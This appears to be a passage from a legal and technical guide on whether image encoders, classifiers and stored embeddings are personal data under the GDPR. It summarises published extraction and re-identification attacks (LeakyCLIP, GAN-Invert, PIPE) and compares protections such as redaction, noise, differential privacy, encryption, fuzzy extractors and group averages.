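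A model is anonymous only if the chance of someone obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. This covers both extracting a person's data directly from the model, even if the result is only probable, and obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

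Some models, such as a voice generator trained to imitate one person, can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data about the people they learned from. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that names each of a firm's 100 employees from their face embeddings. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new picture by looking up the most similar stored embeddings. It consists of those embeddings, so it is personal data whenever they are.

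The test matters to an organisation that only downloads an encoder. If the encoder isn't anonymous and its developer trained it unlawfully, the EDPB expects the organisation to have appropriately assessed how the developer obtained the data, and to know of any finding against the developer by an authority or court. If the developer can show that the encoder is anonymous, unlawful training doesn't affect its later use.

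In the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the French authority tells developers how to apply the test. They should begin with signs that the model may have memorised training data. These include

- names or facial photographs in the training data,
- rare or duplicated records,
- many weights in relation to the amount of data,
- fine-tuning on personal data, and
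- successful attacks on similar models.

A single sign can be enough to require attack tests, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe. The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack extracts personal data, the developer can either stop and assume that all the training data are exposed to that degree, or keep testing to find out which kinds are. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text. Further testing would show whether the reports are exposed too, in which case much stronger protection would be needed.

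The developer has to keep records of the tests. The EDPB says an authority may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance if it can't convince the authority that its measures worked. If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer has to check whether this is a data breach and report it within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. A developer that tested properly isn't necessarily at fault, but the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

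The CNIL warns against automatically applying these criteria to anonymisation in other fields. A controller that has shown its classifier to be anonymous has therefore not shown that the embeddings used to train it are anonymous.

### Training pictures recovered from CLIP

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakyCLIP*, tested whether CLIP reveals its training pictures. Their attacker has CLIP's weights and the exact caption that accompanied the picture during training, but not the picture or its embedding. The attack

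1. retrains a copy of CLIP's image encoder so that tiny changes to a picture affect its embedding less, which makes a search steadier,
2. converts the caption's embedding into an estimate of the picture's embedding, using a table of weights learned from 2,000 other captioned pictures,
3. searches for a picture whose embedding matches the estimate, and
4. sharpens the result with Stable Diffusion, stopping if it drifts too far from the picture found in step 3.

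A result counted as highly similar to the original if it passed four thresholds at once, including a structural similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows how often this happened for 5,000 captioned web pictures and 5,000 face pictures, many of famous people. An earlier attack produced no highly similar results in any of the tests.

| Version of CLIP | Web pictures | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
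| ViT-B/32 | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Most reconstructions were poor. For ViT-B/16, the average structural similarity on the web pictures was only 0.15. Some of the success may also come from Stable Diffusion, since the 4.2% fell to 1.0% without step 4. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the captions alone, 0.4% of its pictures were highly similar, so CLIP contributed something. They report no such check for faces, although an image generator may well have learned what famous people look like. They also didn't use face recognition to confirm that the rebuilt faces matched the right people.

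They then tried to tell from poor reconstructions whether a face had been in CLIP's training data. Their classifiers were right for 83% to 91% of 140 test pictures, half of which CLIP had been trained on. That half all came from one public face collection. If the other half came from elsewhere, the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

Even with these reservations, LeakyCLIP is good evidence that an encoder can leak pictures it learned from. The ViT-B image encoders have about 88 million weights, and CLIP models of this kind learn from hundreds of millions of pictures. With less than one weight per picture, an encoder can memorise some of the pictures but not all of them.

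The attack needs an exact caption, which weakens the case for treating CLIP as personal data under the EDPB's test, because someone who has the caption can often find the picture online. The attack also doesn't work directly on DINOv2, which was trained without captions. It concerns people whose pictures were used to train CLIP, so it doesn't help anyone identify a museum's visitors from their CLIP embeddings.

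### Embeddings recovered from a classifier

A classifier can leak the embeddings it was trained on. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues trained small networks on the embeddings of 100 photographs to tell plants from animals, or one group of dishes from another. The embeddings came from four encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

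After long training, the weights of such a network approximately satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇φ(*x*ᵢ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, *x*ᵢ is a training embedding, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its category, and λᵢ measures how strongly it influenced the result. The last term describes how the network's output φ for that embedding changes with the weights. The attacker, who knows θ, starts with random values for the embeddings and their influence and adjusts them until the sum reproduces θ.

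In the simplest classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, the last term is the embedding itself. Suppose one ill patient has the embedding (3, 1), one healthy patient has (1, 3), and each has an influence of 0.25. The weights are then 0.25 × (3, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 3) = (0.5, −0.5). The attacker can't recover the two embeddings from these weights, because (4, 2) and (2, 4) give the same weights.

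The networks that Oz and colleagues attacked leak much more. Their first layer has 768 × 500 = 384,000 weights, while the 100 training embeddings contain only 76,800 numbers. The CNIL lists this imbalance as a warning sign.

Many of the recovered embeddings led to pictures that clearly resembled the training photographs. Embeddings from DINOv2 were harder to turn into pictures, and those from CLIP often kept only the kind of object. Oz and colleagues selected the best candidates by comparing them with the real embeddings, which an attacker wouldn't have, though they also propose a method that doesn't need them. The experiment used photographs of food and wildlife, and it doesn't establish how well the attack would work on photographs of people or on thousands of pictures.

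For a clinic, a recovered embedding could be a problem even if nobody can turn it into a picture, because it can still be matched to a patient. The embeddings that are hardest for the classifier to categorise are the easiest to recover, so patients with unusual appearances would be most exposed. A classifier that computes a single weighted sum is safer when it works well enough.

### The argument that weights contain no personal data

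The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one isn't processing under the GDPR. A language model breaks text into fragments, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how likely fragments are to follow one another across all the texts. The authority reasoned that neither the fragments nor these relationships point to a particular person, as a vehicle identification number can. It added that attacks which extract training text take expertise and money, and may be illegal.

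The paper says that these relationships take the form of "embeddings", but its reasons for finding no personal data in language models don't extend to stored image embeddings. A language model's embedding of "ller" is one list of numbers that the model uses for every text containing that fragment. An image embedding in a vector store is computed from one picture and kept as a separate entry, often with a case number. It therefore has the link to a particular person that the authority found missing in language models. The authority also accepted that people keep their rights over a system's inputs, outputs and database queries.

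The argument fits encoders better, since their weights also combine what they learned from millions of pictures, but memorisation still counts against it. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all language models memorise some training data, and that the GDPR therefore applies to them after training if people are identifiable. LeakyCLIP suggests that an image encoder can memorise training data too.

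HmbBfDI writes in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that the EDPB's opinion replaces the theses in the authority's 2024 paper. Pesch (2025) reports, from two independent sources, that HmbBfDI expressly gave up its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. A controller therefore can't safely rely on the 2024 paper for an encoder or a classifier, and the paper never covered a store of image embeddings.

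### Removing someone from a trained model

The earlier view still has supporters. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises 30 responses to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner. One sixth held that language models are always anonymous, one sixth that they never are, and the rest wanted a case-by-case assessment. To uphold people's rights, 76% favoured measures around the model, such as output filters. Respondents considered erasing data from a model hardly reliable and retraining too expensive.

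A small classifier trained on embeddings is quick to retrain, so the objection about cost doesn't apply to it. If a patient asks for erasure, the clinic can delete her embedding and retrain the classifier without it, which may take minutes on an ordinary computer. But retraining requires the other patients' embeddings. If the clinic deleted them all after the first training, it can no longer remove one patient's influence from the classifier and may have to discard it. The clinic therefore has to decide before training whether it can justify keeping the embeddings for as long as it uses the classifier. If it can't, the CNIL suggests training methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can influence the model.

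## Replacing or protecting the original embeddings

Besides deleting embeddings that are personal data or keeping them unchanged, a controller can compute new ones from redacted pictures, protect the existing ones with noise or cryptography, or replace them with coarser data such as labels and averages. All of these options except encryption reduce search quality somewhat, and with most of them the GDPR still applies to the data the controller holds.

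### Computing new embeddings from redacted pictures

The police office in DOKIQ would avoid its dilemma if it could redact its scans before embedding them and still find the same cases. Chen and colleagues tested how well this works on about 180,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA, about 360,000 scanned documents from the public RVL-CDIP set, and the office's own scans. For each collection they trained a DINOv2 encoder on the unredacted pictures. They then hid faces or text in one of three ways. Pixelation replaces each small block of pixels with a single colour, blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and masking covers the area with a solid box. On the office's scans they hid all the faces, text, barcodes and machine-readable zones that their software detected, which is the worst case for the search.

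Nobody has a list of correct answers for "similar document", so the evaluation used the original system as the reference. For each query, it counted the 5% of pictures that the original system ranked highest as correct, which was 750 pictures in the office's collection. The score, mean average precision, measures how near the top the new system ranks those pictures.

Suppose a store has 60 cases, and the original system's top three for a query are A, B and C, which count as the right answers. After redaction, the search returns A, X, B, Y, C. The score is the average, across the right answers, of the share of results up to that point that are right. That share is 1 of 1 at A, 2 of 3 at B and 3 of 5 at C, which averages about 0.76, or 76 out of 100. Returning C, B and A first would score 100, because the order among the right answers doesn't matter. In a large store, a random ranking would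 score about 5.

The table shows the results on the office's scans. An original query represents a new case that an investigator compares with closed ones, and a redacted query represents a closed case compared with other closed cases.

| Query | Encoder | Pixelation | Blurring | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | Original | 65.7 | 50.8 | 43.2 |
| Original scan | Best retrained | 46.1 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
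| Redacted scan | Original | 48.0 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| Redacted scan | Best retrained | 46.5 | 45.6 | 40.8 |

Masking, the method that removes the most, did worst with the original encoder. The same happened with the portraits, where original queries scored 73.2 against pixelated faces and 31.0 against masked ones. On the public documents, the score also fell with more redaction, from 85.4 when a quarter of the text areas were blurred to 50.5 when all of them were.

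These scores don't measure how many useful results an investigator would lose, because they cover 750 results and an investigator probably looks at the first ten or twenty. The office could measure that loss more directly by running a sample of queries before and after redaction and asking examiners to mark which of the top results belong to related cases.

#### Why retraining mostly scored worse

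Chen and colleagues retrained the encoder to handle redacted pictures. DINOv2's training compares crops of the same picture, so they took some crops from the original and others from the redacted version. This trains the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings. They trained another variant on redacted pictures alone.

With original scans as queries, every retrained encoder scored below the original one, partly because the score measures agreement with the original encoder. One encoder may place two forms close together because they have the same stamp, and another because they have the same columns. Both can be useful, but the original encoder's results are treated as the right answers, so only that encoder gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this retrieval bias but don't report a control that would show how large it is, such as a second encoder trained on the same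 unredacted pictures from a different random start. If that encoder scored 60, a retrained encoder's 46 would look much better.

Other results suggest that retraining did less damage than the scores imply. A classifier for the person's sex was more accurate with an encoder trained only on blurred portraits (93.4%) than with the original encoder (89.9%). On the office's scans, retraining also helped when both the query and the stored scans were blurred or masked (last two rows of the table).

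Chen and colleagues recommend reusing the original encoder and redacting as little as the law allows. Reusing the encoder is a problem for the office, because its encoder could still contain details from the unredacted scans it was trained on. An organisation that uses the public DINOv2 doesn't have this problem.

### Whether redacted pictures are anonymous

An embedding can't contain details that the encoder never received. If a redacted scan is anonymous for someone, an embedding that a public encoder computes from it is anonymous for them too. The controller therefore has to examine the redacted pictures.

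The redaction methods that best preserve search quality also leave the most information to recover. For example, if a date of birth is pixelated, an attacker who knows the typeface can render every possible date, pixelate each one in the same way and see which produces the same blocks. A solid box prevents this comparison, although its width may still indicate roughly how long a name is.

Faces are harder to guess by trial and error, but a trained model can often undo the redaction. *Fantômas* (2022) systematically tested which face anonymisations a model can reverse, and blurring and pixelation were among them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Face Anonymization Methods on Computer Vision Tasks* (2024), Stenger, Busse and colleagues ran a re-identification attack on several methods. Face recognition rates were low, yet the attack retrieved the right people at a high rate with every method. A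 controller that only checks whether face recognition fails on its redacted pictures can therefore wrongly conclude that the people in them cannot be identified.

According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that study, masking the face protected people best. DeepPrivacy2, which replaces people with generated ones, left a re-identification risk 22 times that of random retrieval. Among 1,000 people, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so 22 times that is 2.2%. This risk is low for any one person but hard to call insignificant across a whole collection.

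#### Rebuilding faces from ten protection methods

In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali attacked ten methods that alter a face so that recognition fails but programs can still estimate age, sex, race and emotion. Some shuffle pixels, some add generated make-up, and some replace the identity using a password. The attacker knows the method but not the password or the settings. They apply the method to public portraits to get pairs of original and protected pictures, then train a network to turn the protected pictures back into the originals.

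The test used people whose pictures the network had never seen. ArcFace searched for each person among 1,000 candidates, using a different photograph of them. It identified the person in 19.5% of the protected pictures on average and in about 87% of the rebuilt ones. For the most resistant protection method, it still identified 74.9% of the rebuilt pictures. With 5,000 candidates, accuracy fell by about 13%. Training took 5.2 hours per method on one graphics processor, which would cost about $12 at the rental price that Kashyap and Ali quote. That effort is not disproportionate under Recital 26.

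Kashyap and Ali also present a proof that a network can reverse any protection of this kind. That conclusion is too broad, because the proof assumes that clearly different faces remain distinguishable after protection. A black box over the face breaks that assumption by making every face look the same. None of the ten methods was a plain black box, so the experiment is strong evidence against subtle alterations but provides little evidence about masking. When Kashyap and Ali strengthened the protection until the identity no longer matched, accuracy on the other tasks fell by 40%.

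Masking hides only what is inside the box. In Chen and colleagues' test, a classifier still got the person's sex right for 84% to 86% of portraits with a masked face, presumably from hair, clothes and neck. Anyone with a copy of the unredacted scan can also match it to the redacted version by the stains, stamps and scanner traces. If the police office keeps the case numbers, the masked scans and their new embeddings remain personal data for that office, although a leak would reveal less.

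### Adding noise to the embeddings

A controller that wants to keep its original embeddings can add a small random number to each entry. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the formula

φ_noisy(*x*) = φ(*x*) + λ*z*

where φ(*x*) is the embedding, *z* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. For text, noise of strength 0.01 severely disrupts ordinary inversion while barely affecting what the embeddings are useful for, according to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026). But the same paper proposes an inversion method built specifically for noisy embeddings, so this protection may fail against an attacker who expects it.

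Noise this weak doesn't prevent matching. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 numbers and length 1. Its similarity to the embedding of a named photograph is typically off by only about 0.01, because most of the random errors cancel. If the right entry has a similarity of 0.90 and the next best has 0.70, an error of that size doesn't change their order. Search and matching use the same calculation, so if the noise is too weak to spoil search, people can still be matched.

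Differential privacy turns this into a measurable guarantee. For a single stored embedding, a procedure *M* meets it if, for any two pictures *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely for one person's picture as for another's, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Someone who steals the output then learns very little about whose picture it came from. If δ is one in 100,000 and the embeddings have length 1, the textbook formula for bell-curve noise requires a standard deviation of about 10. The embeddings' entries are typically around 0.03, so the noise would be hundreds of times larger and the search would return random pictures. Useful systems choose a much larger ε, which weakens the guarantee.

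Experiments on text show the same trade-off. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, trained an attacker to recover the words of a passage from its embedding. For one encoder, the attacker's F1 score was 94% to 98% without protection and 7% to 24% with two differential privacy methods, which also made the embeddings less useful. Their method passes each embedding through a second network that removes much of what ties it to the original text. It reduced the attacker's score to 4% to 5% and kept over 98% of the accuracy on other tasks.

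*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a method that concentrates noise on the numbers that reveal what the user wants to hide. The method leaked less than two standard differential privacy methods on six datasets and performed better on other tasks. A controller might try to adapt it to pictures of documents by aiming the noise at the holder's identity and sparing the layout. That would need its own tests, including one for matching, which the text experiments don't cover. Anyone with the encoder and Liu and colleagues' second network could still run a photograph labelled with a name through them and compare the result with the stored entries.

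#### Disguising the embeddings

Some schemes leave the distances between embeddings intact but hide how the embeddings relate to the encoder. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes one that multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This offers little protection when the search uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, because an attacker can scale every stored embedding back to length 1 without knowing the number.

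Applying the same secret rotation to all the embeddings leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the search works exactly as before. But an attacker who has enough pictures with their stored embeddings can calculate the rotation by alignment and undo it, as with a secret encoder.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) converts text embeddings into approximations of another encoder's embeddings. An existing inversion program then recovered far less of the text, with its ROUGE-L score falling from 77 to about 20, while the search lost only about 1% of the right results among its top 300. Unlike a rotation, the approximation permanently destroys some detail. Its protection for a picture collection would depend on whether an attacker could get enough known pairs to learn to reverse the conversion.

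### Encrypting the embeddings

Encryption makes the embeddings unreadable without a key and doesn't reduce accuracy, since the key restores them exactly. The EDPB accepts that it can support anonymisation by limiting access, but points out that it is reversible. A controller has to consider whether anyone with the encrypted data could decrypt it by reasonable means, for example by breaking the cipher, even if they don't have the key now. Encryption restricts who can identify people but doesn't remove the possibility of identifying them, as anonymisation must.

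A controller that wants to search its embeddings needs the key, so the encrypted embeddings are as personal for that controller as the plain ones. On the EDPB's reading, they are also personal data for a cloud company that hosts them without the key. They may be anonymous for a thief who takes only the encrypted file.

Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* that encryption gives no protection if a thief takes everything a system stores, including the key. A controller can keep the key in separate hardware or with another organisation, but then it has to trust that hardware or organisation.

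Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on a disk, but a program has to decrypt them to compare them. Some schemes can do the comparison on the encrypted numbers. In a simplified version, the stored embedding is (3, 4) and the key is a pair of secret random numbers, (50, 81). The server stores only the sums, (53, 85). For the query (4, 3), it calculates 4×53 + 3×85 = 467. The key holder subtracts 4×50 + 3×81 = 443 and gets 24, the same result as comparing the query with the original embedding (4×3 + 3×4). If the random numbers come from a large enough range, the stored sums reveal nothing about (3, 4).

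In this version the key holder does as much work as the server, and the server sees the query. Homomorphic encryption avoids both drawbacks but needs far more computing time per comparison than working with unencrypted numbers. The search returns the same results as before, so the key holder can still recognise people. World's split iris codes relied on a similar idea, but BayLDA still treated the shares as personal data for the foundation in control.

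### Revocable templates and fuzzy extractors

A person whose face embedding leaks can't replace their face. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745, on protecting biometric information, therefore calls for templates that nobody can reverse or link between two systems, and that the operator can cancel and replace.

*MLP-Hash* (Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2022) passes each face embedding through a small network whose random weights are different for each user, then reduces the outputs to zeros and ones. Suppose the embedding is (3, 1) and the user's weights are (1, −2), (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The weighted sums are 1, −2 and 7. Positive sums become 1 and negative sums become 0, so the code is 101. A new photograph with the embedding (2.8, 1.2) gives 0.4, −1.6 and 6.8, and so the same code. Another person's embedding, (1, 3), gives 011 with the same weights. If the code leaks,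 the operator draws new random weights and stores a new code.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report accuracy on two face datasets that is competitive with earlier methods of the same type. The protection depends partly on keeping the weights secret. A thief with both the code and the weights can process a photograph of a known person in the same way and check whether the codes match. The codes are also of little use for finding similar pictures, because codes made with different weights can't be compared.

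#### How a fuzzy extractor works

Websites store a hash of a password, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly reverse, and hash what the user types at login to see whether it matches. This fails for faces because two photographs of the same face give different hashes. A fuzzy extractor corrects small differences before hashing.

Suppose an embedding is a single number, 23, and the system rounds to multiples of 10. At registration it finds the nearest multiple, 20, and stores the offset, −3, with a hash of 23. A new photograph gives 24. The system adds the offset to get 21, rounds this to 20, then subtracts the offset to get 23. The hashes match, although the system did not store 23 itself.

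The stored offset is the weakness. It reveals that the original number is 3 more than a multiple of 10, and over the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, such hints add up. In an attack called PIPE, Prabhakar and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a face from the offsets alone. They trained it on pictures of 9,177 people and tested it on 1,000 others from each of three face datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the face encoder FaceNet accepted the rebuilt face as the same person.

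The PIPE attack succeeded for 61% to 99.8% of people when their face embeddings were protected by three versions of an existing fuzzy extractor. It succeeded for practically everyone when FaceNet embeddings were unprotected, so leaving them unprotected isn't safe either. One of the three versions picks the rounding point at random. Older attacks succeeded against that version only 0.8% to 5.5% of the time, but PIPE succeeded 66.5% of the time on the same data, so a controller relying on the older attacks would have judged it safe.

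Under a different scheme, Prabhakar and colleagues could calculate a picture's embedding exactly when the system held two records of it. This worked for all 1,000 pictures they tried.

#### A version that stores no offset

Prabhakar and colleagues then designed Snapper-FE, which rounds the embedding first and stores only hashes. In the one-number example, it would round 23 to 20 and store the hash of 20. The real scheme splits an embedding of 504 numbers into 21 blocks, rounds and hashes each block, and accepts a new photograph if at least 4 of the 21 hashes match. PIPE did no better against it than random guessing.

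Rounding reduces accuracy because a new photograph that gives 26 would round to 30 and fail to match. The table shows how often each system accepted the right person and how often it accepted a stranger.

| Dataset | Right person, unprotected | Right person, Snapper-FE | Stranger, unprotected | Stranger, Snapper-FE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 91.1% | 83.5% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | 67.1% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
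| LFW | 94.5% | 89.4% | 1.2% | 5.4% |

In a test on 1,000 people, taking several photographs at the door and using the majority result raised the first figure above 92% and lowered the second below 2%. A check takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

The security proof assumes that each block is hard enough to guess, and Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring this for real faces to future work. The assumption matters because every block has its own hash, so an attacker can guess the blocks one at a time.

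Snapper-FE suits a login, where the system knows whose record to check, but not a search. At a false match rate of 4%, comparing one photograph with the gym chain's 20,000 former members would wrongly match about 800 of them. Snapper-FE also doesn't rank its matches, so an examiner couldn't use it to find similar documents.

The stored hashes usually remain personal data for the operator, and biometric data, since their purpose is to confirm who someone is. BayLDA's reasoning about World's irreversible iris codes applies here.

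### Keeping only labels or averages

Many uses don't need an embedding for each picture. An office that wants to know which kinds of forged documents are becoming more common could run a classifier over its embeddings, keep labels such as the document model and the type of forgery, and delete the embeddings. It could then still list all cases with the same label, but could no longer rank cases by similarity.

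Labels protect people if many records share each combination. Five yes-or-no labels allow 32 combinations, so 30,000 documents would average about 940 per combination. Twenty such labels allow more than a million combinations, and most documents would be unique again. Even with few labels, a rare value can single out a record, such as the only passport in the collection from a very small country. A case number stored beside the labels makes the record personal data, however many records share those labels.

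A controller can go further by averaging the embeddings of all passports of one model and assigning each new scan to the nearest average. This identifies the passport model but can't retrieve an earlier case. The average must cover many different people, because an average over ten photographs of one person still describes that person and probably works better for face matching than any single embedding.

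The EDPB considers averages generally harder to exploit than individual records, but warns that someone may be able to combine several of them. In its example, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report gives €480,000 for five of them. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The same subtraction works on embeddings, and a deletion request can make it possible. Suppose a museum publishes the average embedding of ten visitors, (0.3, 0.5). One visitor asks for erasure, and the museum publishes a new average of the remaining nine, (0.25, 0.5). Ten times the first average is (3, 5), and nine times the second is (2.25, 4.5). The difference, (0.75, 0.5), is the embedding the visitor asked the museum to delete. The museum can reduce this risk by using larger groups and updating the average only after many changes.

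Differential privacy also needs much less noise for averages. Replacing one person among 1,000 changes the average by at most a thousandth as much as it could change a single embedding, so a thousandth of the noise is enough. At ε = 1, the noise strength falls from about 10 to about 0.01, the level that barely affected the text embeddings. A controller can therefore publish a single average of 1,000 people with a strong guarantee and still have a usable result. Each further average that includes the same people weakens the guarantee.

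### Comparing the options

The table assumes that the controller deletes everything not listed in the second column. It gives the likely legal status, but the controller still has to follow the decision procedure for its own collection.

| Option | What the controller keeps | What the search loses | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Original embeddings | Nothing | Personal data if the controller can match them to people or holds a case number that leads to a name |
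| Pixelation before embedding | Pixelated pictures and new embeddings | Agreement with the original search falls to 65.7 on DOKIQ | Probably still personal, because attackers can often undo pixelation |
| Masking before embedding | Masked pictures and new embeddings | Agreement falls to 43.2 on DOKIQ | Can be anonymous if the boxes cover every identifying detail, no case number remains and no relevant party has the originals |
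| Weak noise | Altered embeddings | Very little in tests on text | As without protection, because matching still works |
| Noise with a strong privacy guarantee | Heavily altered embeddings | Practically everything | Probably anonymous, but useless for search |
| Encryption | Encrypted embeddings and the key | No accuracy, but searching without decrypting takes much more computing time | Personal for the key holder, possibly anonymous for a thief without the key |
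| Revocable templates or fuzzy extractors | Codes or hashes for each person | Ranking by similarity. Login checks are less accurate with Snapper-FE | Personal and usually biometric data for the operator |
| Labels | A few categories per picture | Ranking within a category | Can be anonymous if many people share each combination and no case number remains |
| Group averages | One average for many people | All individual cases | Usually anonymous for large groups, if nobody can subtract one average from another |
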